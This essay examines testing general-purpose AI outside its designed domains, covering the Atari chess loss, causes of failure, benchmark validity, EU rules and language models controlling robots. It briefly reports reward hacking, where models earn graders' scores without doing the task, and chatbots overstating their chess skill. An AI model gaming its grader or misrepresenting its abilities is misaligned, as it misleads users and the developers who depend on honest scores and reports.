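# Testing general-purpose AI in domains it was not built for, and whether failures there reflect training choices or inherent limits

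## What a domain test measures and where a model's abilities come from

Developers train general-purpose AI models on very broad data and offer them for many kinds of work, from drafting letters to writing software or answering medical questions. A domain test scores such a model on a set of tasks from one field. Scores vary widely between fields, often in ways that don't match what people find hard, and researchers disagree about why.

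A small test of this sort drew wide attention in June 2025. Robert Caruso, an engineer at the software company Citrix, was discussing the history of computer chess with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, when it offered to play against *Video Chess*, a 1979 game for the Atari 2600 console. The game has four kilobytes of code and looks one or two moves ahead. Caruso ran it in an emulator at beginner level, and ChatGPT lost. PC Gamer's *ChatGPT got 'absolutely wrecked' at chess by the 48-year-old Atari VCS* reports, from Caruso's LinkedIn post, that over 90 minutes ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, mistook rooks for bishops, overlooked pawn forks (a pawn attacking two pieces at once) and tried to move pieces that the Atari had already captured. Caruso had to correct its account of the board several times a turn, and replacing the Atari's piece icons with standard chess notation did not help. He found some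 of ChatGPT's advice solid when it had the position right.

This is thin evidence, since it comes from one game, known from the account of the man who ran it, and OpenAI has since replaced the model several times. The reactions to the match have lasted better. In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus counted the loss among many signs that language models lack a "world model", a stable internal record of the things in a situation that a system updates as they change. Every ordinary chess program keeps such a record of the board. Marcus thought the defect extended far beyond chess. Caruso leaned the same way. In remarks quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT lost badly to Atari's 1979 Video Chess engine*, he asked whether losing track of a board differs from forgetting other crucial context in a conversation.

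Others thought the contest meaningless. Hong, in *An Atari game from 1979 “wrecked” ChatGPT in chess*, quotes the IBM engineer Chris Hay: "People are using ChatGPT to do too many things." Hay describes chess as a search problem, in which a player looks through a branching tree of possible continuations and ranks the outcomes. Atari's programmers wrote their code to do this, whereas OpenAI trained ChatGPT to predict the next word. New Atlas' *ChatGPT takes on a 1977 Atari at chess* makes the converse point that the chess engine Stockfish would be just as helpless if asked about the history of chess.

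This dispute involves two questions. The first is whether anyone should test a product on a task its makers did not design it for. The second is what a failure shows: that the developer never trained the model for the domain, or that something in the model's design or training method limits it. Answering one question does not settle the other. A person may think the Atari match unfair and still believe that language models have deep limits, or think the match well worth playing and attribute the result to a lack of training for it. Either way, the argument depends on how a model acquires its abilities.

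### From raw text to a working system

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, defines general-purpose AI by contrast with systems that specialise in one function or domain. Under European Union law, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a general-purpose model must show "significant generality", do many different kinds of task well, and be suitable for use in other companies' products. Draft guidelines from July 2025, summarised in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), add a minimum of 10²³ arithmetical operations in training and exclude large models that do only one thing, such as transcription, weather forecasting or gaming. A network that played only chess would therefore fall outside the definition whatever its size. None of these texts lists the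 tasks that a general-purpose model should be able to do, so we cannot tell from the label whether chess is one of them.

The model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple numerical units joined by connections. Training sets the strengths of these connections, which are called weights. Most leading models share a design called the transformer, in which a mechanism called attention lets the network draw on the most relevant parts of its input.

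Training begins with pretraining. The developer gathers a huge amount of text, mostly from the internet, filters it, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network predicts each token from the ones before it, and after each error an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token slightly more likely. The developer doesn't specify what the network should learn. Grammar, facts, common chess openings and many other patterns make the next token easier to predict, so the weights come to reflect them to the extent that the text contains them.

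Leading companies publish little about how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI has released the complete record of one training run. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the larger of their two models, with 32 billion parameters (roughly, weights), was pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens. Getting from the start of pretraining to the test of the finished reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors. About 47 of those days went to pretraining and the two shorter stages that followed, midtraining and an extension that taught the model to handle long documents.

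Midtraining is a recent term with no agreed definition, as *OctoThinker* (2025) notes, tracing it on hearsay to an OpenAI job advertisement from mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) offers a workable definition. It describes a phase between pretraining and the final stages in which the developer mixes general text with specialised material such as code and mathematics, using less data than in pretraining but more than in the final stages. According to Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, developers use it to strengthen chosen abilities, such as mathematics, coding and reasoning, while keeping the general competence from pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues built a midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens, less than a fiftieth of the pretraining total. They aimed it at code, mathematics and general-knowledge questions,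 and included worked chains of reasoning to prepare the model for the next stage of training.

Post-training comes next. The developer usually first shows the model good answers to imitate, and may then train it on pairs of better and worse answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and a grader scores the attempts. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the field for Epoch AI, a research group that also runs benchmarks based on games, describe an RL environment as a simulated workplace or problem set, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a software project with a bug in it. A task adds an instruction and a grader, which is usually automatic. In one of their examples, the environment is a replica of the Airbnb website, the instruction is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates, and the grader checks the final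 answer. The training algorithm compares the scored attempts and adjusts the model's weights to make what it did in the successful ones more likely. The first environments covered mathematics and programming, and later ones added office work. The grader's score is the only guide in this process, and models find ways to earn it without doing the task as intended, such as looking up the solution. The interviewees worried about this "reward hacking" more than about any other flaw in an environment.

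The training distribution is the range of tasks and data a model was trained on across all these stages, together with their proportions. Researchers call a task out-of-distribution if it is unlike anything well represented there. The proportions matter as much as the range, since a subject can appear in the pretraining text but never come up in reinforcement learning.

A model's capability profile is its pattern of strengths and weaknesses across domains, and a new training recipe can change it a great deal. Ettinger and colleagues report results for two of their institute's models, both with 32 billion parameters. On the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools, Olmo 3.1 Think scores 78.1 and the older Olmo 2 scores 0.9. The newer model also does better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but it does worse on PopQA, a test of factual recall, scoring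 30.9 against Olmo 2's 37.2. The models differ in too many ways to attribute these changes to a single stage of training.

A model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. Its performance can still vary widely, because people always use it through other software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. In a test, the surrounding software is called the harness (the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it "scaffolding"). It determines what the model sees, what it can look back on and what it can do, such as run code or search the web. Caruso's harness consisted of an ordinary chat window and Caruso's own work relaying the moves and correcting the board.

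A model's performance also depends on how long it spends on a problem. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without this step answered "a sugar cube", while a reasoning system considered a pencil and a candle before arriving at a coffee bean.

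A domain test measures a model together with a harness, on particular tasks and under particular settings. If the harness includes a calculator, the score on arithmetic partly reflects the calculator. If the harness lacks something the model needs, the score will be lower than the model could reach.

### Five causes of a failure

The simplest cause of failure is that the domain is rare or absent in the training data, and the same network would do better if its developer added more of it. Languages are the standard example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that models generally perform worse in languages with little presence online than they do in English.

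A learning limit occurs when the network could represent a solution, meaning that some setting of its weights would produce the right answers, but the training method does not find that setting or needs far more examples than a person would. In reinforcement learning, for example, if a model fails a task on all 128 attempts, every attempt earns the same score, so the algorithm has no better attempt to favour and the model learns nothing from the task. Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore look for tasks on which a model succeeds at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Adding easier tasks can help, because after some training on those the model may begin to solve tasks it previously always failed.

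No amount of data or practice can remove an architectural limit while the network's design stays the same. For example, a transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers. If it has to give an immediate one-word answer to a calculation in which every step depends on the one before, with no shortcut, then beyond some length the calculation needs more steps than the layers can perform. Letting the model write down its working avoids this limit, because each written token brings another pass through the layers. A system can therefore sometimes overcome a limit of the network it contains.

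Some failures start earlier, with poor input. A model asked to count the letters in "strawberry" may receive the word as two or three tokens, each a single code number, so it has no direct access to the letters. Putting spaces between the letters changes the input without changing the weights. Similarly, if the software shrinks a scanned page before the network processes it, small print can vanish, and the model will then misread a table that it could have interpreted correctly as text.

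The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model scores under a given test set-up and what it could score with better prompts, tools or settings. A model that multiplies two twelve-digit numbers incorrectly in a plain chat may get the right answer every time if it can run code. The plain-chat result is accurate for that set-up but understates what the model can do with tools.

The Atari match is compatible with all five. GPT-4o may have had little practice in playing whole games, though outsiders can seldom check this. But Marcus points out that the rules of chess and probably millions of games are in any recent model's training data, which would fit a learning limit at least as well. ChatGPT correctly told Marcus that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but it made such a jump in a game that a reader sent in. New Atlas blamed the architecture ("It's the way they're built"), but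 a lost game can't show whether the design or the training was at fault. Researchers would need to train networks on chess to find out. The Atari's crude icons may have been poor input, though ChatGPT played no better from notation. Hay thought chess was the wrong job for a language model, but he also bet that ChatGPT could probably win if it were allowed to write code and given a notepad to keep track of the game. He was guessing that there was an elicitation gap, and did not report testing it.

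If a model was "not built for" chess in the sense that its developer did not train it for the game, the phrase refers only to missing training data, which is one of the five causes.

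## The case for and against testing a model outside what it was built for

Someone who uses ChatGPT to draft letters learns almost nothing from its loss to an Atari console at chess. A law firm choosing between models would do better to test them on legal work, and a chess loss would not undermine a good result there. This objection holds whenever the tester wants to know how well a model does its intended job. Caruso, however, wanted to know whether losing track of a board is a sign of losing track of other things. A chess game could help answer that only alongside evidence that models which lose track of boards also lose track of conversations, and the match provided no such evidence.

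There is also little need for a language model to play chess when Stockfish does it so well. A model can hand such work to another program or, as Hay suggested, write one. On this view, training a language model to play unaided is a waste of effort, and so is testing how badly it plays. The argument is strong for chess and arithmetic, where good tools exist, but weaker for newly invented games or small office tasks that no software company has thought worth automating. The model must also recognise that it needs help. According to Hong, language models in 2025 could not yet settle on winning as a goal and work out which tools they needed to achieve it.

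Poor set-ups probably distort results more in unfamiliar domains than in familiar ones, because developers have had years to work out how to connect a model to a code editor and much less time to work out how to connect one to a robot. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the risks of the company's models, found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly. They could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller, a separate program already trained to move the robot. *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026) gives a second example, from tests that Nvidia reported in October 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on a robot benchmark when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding software, and 66.3% when it generated the robot's actions directly. Programs trained specially for robots scored 51%. An evaluator who tried only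 the weaker set-up would have understated the model's score by 8.5 points, though a low score is misleading only when someone presents it as the most the model can do.

Publishing a test gives developers a target. If a model fails at a task in public, its developer can add examples of that task to the next training run, which raises the score without showing that the model copes any better with unfamiliar work. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, recall that the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, to make its products look better. They also describe a subtler harm from the 1960s, when the contest to build better chess programs led AI researchers to concentrate on searching deep trees of moves and neglect other problems and methods. These are good reasons to keep test questions secret and replace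 them often, though doing so costs money, but a model's first result still has value because its developer had not yet prepared it for the test.

Press coverage often treats a lack of training as a lack of ability. Hong quotes a typical headline about the match, "AI schooled by 50-year-old Atari", and writes that many sceptics took the result as proof that generative AI has no intelligence. One loss with five possible causes cannot support that conclusion. People also read too much into successes. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English-language tasks, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". These mistakes are reasons to draw narrower conclusions from tests, not to stop testing.

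### Reasons to test anyway

People use these models well outside what the developers planned, most seriously when they ask about their health. Users have difficulty keeping to a product's intended uses because the product gives them little help in finding out what those are. By Caruso's account, ChatGPT suggested the match, described itself as a strong player and predicted an easy win. Microsoft's Copilot, which also lost to the Atari, claimed to think 10 to 15 moves ahead. Ash Minhas, a manager at IBM whom Hong interviewed, attributes this confidence to training that rewards models for sounding helpful. People who cannot learn a model's limits by asking it need someone to test it for them. This argument applies only to domains where people rely on models, so it supports testing medical answers far more than testing chess.

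Developers also market their models as general. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, describes it as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (artificial general intelligence), which Franzen (2026) used as a headline. A company that makes such a broad claim can hardly object to broad tests. But OpenAI defines AGI more narrowly than the slogan suggests, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet that definition and still play board games badly. The announcement claims leading results in specific fields: computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. The definition does justify testing across paid occupations, including those for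 which the company offered no benchmark, because a claim about most work cannot rest on a sample that the company chose.

A more ambitious argument for such testing is that it gives a better measure of generalisation, a model's ability to handle problems unlike those it trained on. Practice raises a score whether or not it improves this ability, so a high score in a well-prepared domain could reflect practice, generalisation or both. On a task that nobody prepared for, little of the score can come from practice. (The AI researcher François Chollet based a definition of intelligence on much the same idea.) Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) gives an example. Staff bought a piece of IKEA furniture, laid out and labelled its parts, gave several models the instruction manual and asked at which step each part is first used. The best models of spring 2026 scored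 around 40%. Rough trials suggested that a person could finish the task in well under half an hour.

Developers rarely disclose their training data, though, so the tester may be wrong about what a model has seen. An invented or secret task avoids most of this problem, which is why Epoch AI keeps one of its games secret. A single task is also a very small sample of what a model has not practised. The furniture test depends on reading pictures, and Epoch AI considers models weaker at that than at reasoning about text, so the low score may be due more to poor vision than to the task being new.

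Finally, a model may acquire an ability that its developer never aimed for. A developer that tests only what it trained for will miss such an ability, and if the ability is dangerous, the public may discover it first. Robot control is the best recent example, although it may have been less accidental than it first looks.

### Language models at the controls of a robot

In earlier robots that used language models, separate software usually controlled the movement. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes SayCan, a 2022 Google system in which a language model broke a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps and another program carried them out. A year later, Google researchers took a language model that could process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations, producing a specialised model that output a series of positions for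 the robot's gripper. GPT-6 Astra was not known as a specialised robotics model when OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026. The following week, an employee in the company's robotics group showed it painting a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, specifying the gripper's movements itself. It briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, ahead of the specialised models.

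Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a broader test from November. The firm, which benchmarks AI models, gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models used coding harnesses that let them write and run programs. Three of the ten tasks required a model to work out an answer and then perform it: playing a given melody on a toy piano, delivering checkmate in one move, and adding a number on an abacus. Three more were putting a box on a shelf, a dish in a dishwasher and laundry in a washing machine. The other four were fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor, pouring water through a coffee dripper, watering plants and walking to a goal.

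For each task, a model had five practice episodes, each in a new scene, and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten more scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and details, starting each with a copy of those files.

GPT-6.2 Astra, an updated version of the September model, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol, another OpenAI model, in 41. With partial credit, their scores out of 100 were 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7. Results varied sharply by task. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect on the piano, the abacus and the conveyor, and every model reached the goal in every walking episode, so those four tasks accounted for 40 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes. Across all the models, only five dishes were put in the rack in 90 episodes, and no model got any laundry into the machine.

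Controlling physical robots is harder. The robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra operate two-armed robots on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. The model's average success rate was 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It also unfolded a T-shirt, a task models had failed in all 143 earlier attempts. But using these models to control robots is still slow and expensive. 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) describes a run in which GPT-6 Astra took four hours and $55 to put a pen in a holder, while a BMW production line allows 37 seconds for loading a part.

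It is unclear how far Astra's ability to control robots was unplanned. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports the company's account that its researchers began the year expecting to reach robotics through video-generating models such as Sora, then found that general-purpose models could control robots directly. OpenAI dissolved its separate robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group. However, 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026) cites a Business Insider investigation of an OpenAI laboratory in San Francisco where about 100 people, working in three shifts, collected robot data. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of that data was used to train Astra. OpenAI also designed the model to operate ordinary software, including 3D design programs, and spatial skill from that work may have carried over to robots.

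By November, OpenAI had also had two months to prepare for robot tests, so the September demonstrations are better evidence that the ability was unplanned. The November scores are more useful for judging what current models can do. Claude Fable 5.2's 43 successes make it unlikely that the results depended entirely on OpenAI's robot data.

The demonstrations that startled roboticists came after the model's release, which is worrying for safety. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, suggests that AI agents may soon be able to use any physical robot or internet-connected device, and notes both the potential and the risk. Testing a model in an unplanned domain protects people only if somebody does it before release. Nobody can test every domain, so developers have to guess which unplanned abilities would be dangerous and look for those.

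### What a benchmark score stands for

Many disputes over domain tests are about what psychologists call construct validity. A construct is something a tester cannot observe directly, such as mathematical reasoning. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses "construct validity" to mean the degree to which a test's scores are evidence for claims about the construct. Keeping a stable record of a situation is also a construct, and Marcus's reading of the Atari match depends on the chess moves, which anyone can observe, being a good measure of it.

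Raji and colleagues directed this criticism at the benchmarks that AI researchers treated as general. GLUE's makers presented it, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, as a test of general language understanding. They chose its tasks from 30 proposals gathered in an informal survey of colleagues, and rejected some because of licensing problems or complicated formats. Every task was in English and asked for a judgement about one sentence or a pair of sentences. ImageNet's makers wanted to map the world of objects, but took their categories from a database of English words built for another purpose. In the 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India.

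Raji and colleagues conclude that no dataset can be general, however many tasks it includes, because any collection is finite and reflects somebody's choices. They would reserve benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks and recommend other methods for broad abilities, such as systematic sets of test items, analysis of errors, and removing parts of a system to find out what each contributes. Their argument counts equally against using the Atari match to measure intelligence and against a developer inferring generality from benchmarks it chose itself. It may go too far in one respect, since a finite sample can support a general claim if the tester draws it systematically from a defined population, as opinion pollsters do. GLUE did not meet that condition because its makers had never defined the population.

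The problem persisted after GLUE. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 78.2% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Exams written for people can also mislead when used to test models. Students take AIME, a school mathematics competition, without calculators, so its problems use convenient numbers, and a good score does not predict how a model will handle larger ones.

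*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) draws on this review and calls many benchmarks "largely useless", a stronger claim than the review makes. Bean and colleagues recorded what benchmark makers had reported, and a test can be valid even if its makers never argued that it was. When two of their reviewers coded the same article, they also agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement.

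*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two standard requirements for validity, both of which evaluators can check with data. Scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). To answer Caruso's question, a researcher could test many models on chess, on other games with changing positions, and on long conversations in which the facts change. If chess scores correlated only with other chess scores, the match would not support Marcus's wider conclusion.

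### General-purpose models in European law

The European Union's AI Act regulates some AI systems by their purpose, so one that selects job applicants or assesses credit counts as high-risk. A general-purpose model has no single use to assess, so the Act defines it by what it can do. Under *Recital 97*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the definition should rest on a model's "key functional characteristics". The European Commission quotes the definition as applying "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so a developer cannot avoid it by advertising a broadly capable model as a writing assistant.

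The Commission's final guidelines, from July 2025, treat the threshold of 10²³ operations as indicative, so a broadly capable model below it can still count as general-purpose, as Freshfields explains. When a company builds a general-purpose model into recruitment software, the rules for that use apply to the software as well. These use-based rules do not always depend only on the maker's stated purpose. Under draft guidance described by Paul, Weiss, AI in regulated products such as machinery and toys could also be classed as high-risk because of the ways it could realistically fail.

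The two sets of rules now have different timetables. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. National Law Review reports that it postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit assessment to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. The law did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. According to FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, the Commission's AI Office has had full powers to investigate and enforce since 2 August 2026.

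Providers of the most advanced or most influential models must evaluate them for systemic risk. The European Commission includes under this term both threats to fundamental rights and safety and the loss of control over a model. Providers must also notify the Commission of such models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. They can demonstrate compliance through an approved code of practice or by other adequate means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

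None of this obliges a provider to test whether its model can play chess, but an evaluator worried about loss of control has to look beyond the advertised uses. Public benchmarks offer little help with this. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the AI Act's list of model capabilities. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned the tendency to state falsehoods as fact and 31.2% concerned reliable performance. No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. The analysis included only public benchmarks, so developers may have private tests for these abilities.

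### Fitness for a use, generalisation and risk

To find out whether a model is fit for a particular use, a tester should copy that use as closely as possible, with the same kinds of case and the same tools. If users have only a chat window, the tester should use only a chat window too. The tester should also measure cost and speed, not just accuracy. By that standard the four-hour pen placement was a failure, even though the pen ended up in the holder.

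A test of generalisation needs tasks that the model has not practised, varied enough that one weakness, such as poor vision, does not decide the result. The tester should fix the amount of practice in advance, as Artificial Analysis did with its five episodes. Letting the model use a chess engine would spoil a test of whether it can learn chess, because the engine would do the unfamiliar part, but it would be acceptable in a test of fitness for use.

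A test of risk should measure how much a model could do for someone determined to get the most out of it. The tester should therefore allow every tool and treat a low score as provisional until skilled people have tried hard to raise it. In the least successful of Anthropic's set-ups, models controlled the robot's joints directly. Anyone who had tried only that set-up might have concluded that language models could not operate robots at all.

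## The view that capability profiles reflect what developers train for and sell

One explanation for a model's poor performance in some domains is commercial. Training a model for a particular kind of work takes money and staff, and developers provide them where they expect customers. On this view, a model writes excellent software and plays a board game badly because its developer chose to train it for programming but not for the game.

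Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has given a well-known version of this view. In Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), the transcript of a talk from April, he asks how one model can rework 100,000 lines of code and yet tell him to walk to a car wash 50 metres away when he wants to wash his car. His tentative answer is "some kind of combination of 'verifiable' plus 'labs care'", meaning that models are strong where software can check the answer and the developer wants the ability. In a post about the talk, Karpathy (2026) tied developers' interest to money, writing that revenue and market size dictate what the leading companies put into reinforcement learning, but he was still not fully satisfied with this account.

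The commercial view can be set out as an argument:

1. Training a model for a particular domain is costly, so developers cannot do it for every domain.
2. Developers spend the effort where they expect revenue.
3. Ability in a domain rises mostly where developers spend effort on it.
4. So a weak domain shows neglect.

Premise 3 rules out most improvement without effort, so an ability that appeared without training would count against it. Even if the premise is true, a developer could still have tried hard and failed. Inferring neglect from a low score therefore also requires assuming that effort reliably works, and a domain that stayed weak despite heavy training would count against that assumption.

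### What it costs to train for one domain

The first expense is building tasks for reinforcement learning. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, a model uses a working copy of Excel to make a pivot table of revenue by region from raw data. A grader compares the result with a reference solution. Somebody has to program the copy, invent the data, write the solution and look for ways a model could earn the score without doing the work. If the model makes 64 attempts and ten produce the right table, training makes it more likely to repeat the steps in those ten. Once it succeeds about 70% of the time, the developer may discard the task and need a harder one.

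The people Barber and Denain interviewed for their January 2026 study mostly put the price of a training task at $200 to $2,000, with rare software tasks at $20,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a good replica of a product like Slack. Exclusive use costs four or five times as much. Developers also pay for computing, which Mechanize, a seller of training environments, estimates at about $2,400 per task. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) gives a guess of $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task.

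Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is expensive partly because the model learns little from each attempt. In pretraining it learns from every token, but in this kind of training, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, it may produce thousands or even millions of tokens before it receives any feedback.

These sums are still small for a leading developer. A thousand tasks to improve a model at an obscure board game or a branch of accounting would cost $2 million at $2,000 each, and Mechanize's figure implies another $2.4 million for computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection of around $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026, so the project would cost about 0.02% of that. A thousand tasks might not be enough, but OpenAI could afford many such projects.

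Skilled staff time is harder to obtain. The interviewees named quality control and managing experts as the main obstacles to producing more tasks. AI researcher Andrew Ng's *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* describes how researchers who want a model to handle one niche in healthcare or finance must find or generate relevant data, then clean, deduplicate and paraphrase it. Premise 1 is therefore sound if "costly" includes staff time, but doubtful if it means only money.

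Domains that require physical work are an exception, because money matters there too. Kourabi and Patel (2026) point out in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that one biological experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours. At $1,000 an experiment, 64 attempts at one task would cost $64,000, whereas 64 attempts at a coding task cost very little.

### Where developers spend the effort

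Barber and Denain found that enterprise workflows, such as filing expense reports, making slides from a brief and updating customer records, had become a major growth area in the market for environments. One founder of an environment company expected this work to "explode" in 2026 because "labs index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Founders know what their customers order, but they don't always know what those customers do with it, and they have an interest in describing a growing market. The market also excludes tasks that developers build in-house.

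Kourabi and Patel, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, count more than 35 companies selling environments, and coding environments are the most sought after. They believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen of these companies and that OpenAI buys from fewer but spends more on data overall. OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to train ChatGPT Agent, which operates a browser. Spending on photography, music and design had also begun to rise.

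Coding is both lucrative and easy to turn into training tasks, and developers might favour it for either reason or both, so it is a poor test of the commercial motive. Programmers publish corrections to their code on GitHub, often with automatic tests that fail before the correction and pass after it. Kourabi and Patel describe a project that filtered 450,000 such changes down to 21,336 usable tasks, with a language model writing the installation instructions.

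Work that pays well but is harder to turn into tasks is more informative. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents with the American labour market. They used a language model to match a sample of the benchmarks' 72,342 tasks to a government catalogue of occupations, and found that the model's matches agreed with human judgements about 90% of the time. The tasks were concentrated in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of American workers. Other fields where people work largely on computers had hardly any:

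| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

The benchmarks covered skills just as unevenly. Many tasks involved finding information or working with computers, but very few involved dealing with other people, even though most jobs require it. Wang and colleagues conclude that "methodological convenience" explains the pattern better than economic value does. Benchmark makers prefer tasks they can state in a few words and check automatically.

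This weakens premise 2, though only indirectly. Many benchmark makers are academics with nothing to sell, and their choices may differ from those of a company planning a training run. Wages are also only a rough guide to what an AI company could charge. Managers earn high salaries, but their employers may not want to pay for a model to do that work. The study does show that a large payroll is not enough to attract effort, at least from benchmark makers.

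### What developers have said about their priorities

Developers have sometimes admitted to favouring one ability over another. Anthropic wrote in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, its announcement of a model released in February 2025, that it had "optimized somewhat less for math and computer science competition problems" and concentrated on tasks closer to how businesses use language models.

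Benchmark results fit this statement fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 141 on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks, the same score as a model OpenAI released in December 2024. But on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, Claude scored 58% and OpenAI's model scored 73%. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude was slightly ahead, 79% to 77%.

But Anthropic's previous model, released four months earlier, had scored 8% on the mock competition. Claude's score rose by 50 percentage points on the kind of problem the company had decided to emphasise less. "Somewhat less" may still have meant a lot of training on mathematics, or the model may have gained from training on other things. A DeepSeek model from January 2025 scored 139 on the index but only 53% on the mock competition, so models of similar overall strength varied widely on this test anyway.

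Users complained that GPT-5.2's prose was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with that of GPT-4.5, a model from February 2025. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* quotes the reply that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave at a meeting with developers in January 2026, "I think we just screwed that up." He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. "We have limited bandwidth here," he said, "and sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another."

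This is direct evidence that a company's priorities can shape a model's capability profile, but weaker evidence that revenue set those priorities. People often use chatbots to write, and OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.5 as useful for improving writing, so there was a market for good prose. The company may have given prose lower priority because it is harder to grade than code. A chief executive also has a reason to blame priorities, since neglect sounds easier to fix than a limit of the technology.

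### Whether ability follows the effort

In the talk for Sequoia Capital, Karpathy gives the example of chess, which GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5. Many people took this for general progress, but he had read that OpenAI added a huge amount of chess data to the pretraining text. He offers no source beyond having seen it on the internet. If the story is right, it supports the idea that training choices shape abilities. It doesn't support the idea that developers choose training data based on what they can sell, because OpenAI has no obvious way to earn money from a chatbot's chess, and Karpathy says only that someone at the company decided to add the data.

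Office software fits the whole argument better. Companies advertise models that are better at producing slides and spreadsheets, and Kourabi and Patel attribute these gains directly to additional reinforcement learning. They do not compare models with and without that training.

Some abilities appear without targeted training. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, can zoom in on a photograph, run calculations and work out where someone took it. Patel and Kourabi (2025) write in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that OpenAI did not explicitly train the model for this. The ability apparently came with learning to use tools and reason about images. GPT-6 Astra's control of robots may be a larger example, although nobody outside OpenAI knows how much robot data went into the model. Such cases are why premise 3 needs the word "mostly". If they are common, a developer's budget will be a poor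 guide to what its models can do.

A rising score may also exaggerate what the effort achieved. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), a speaker named Cai criticised suppliers that sell both a benchmark and training data for it. Such a supplier hires experts, who use a chatbot to think up plausible tasks and then solve them. The supplier then packages the tasks on which a model disagrees with the experts as a difficult benchmark. Buying the training data raises the developer's score, but the tasks may have little to do with the job they supposedly represent. Redwood Research makes a related forecast that abilities that are easy to check will outpace usefulness in real work.

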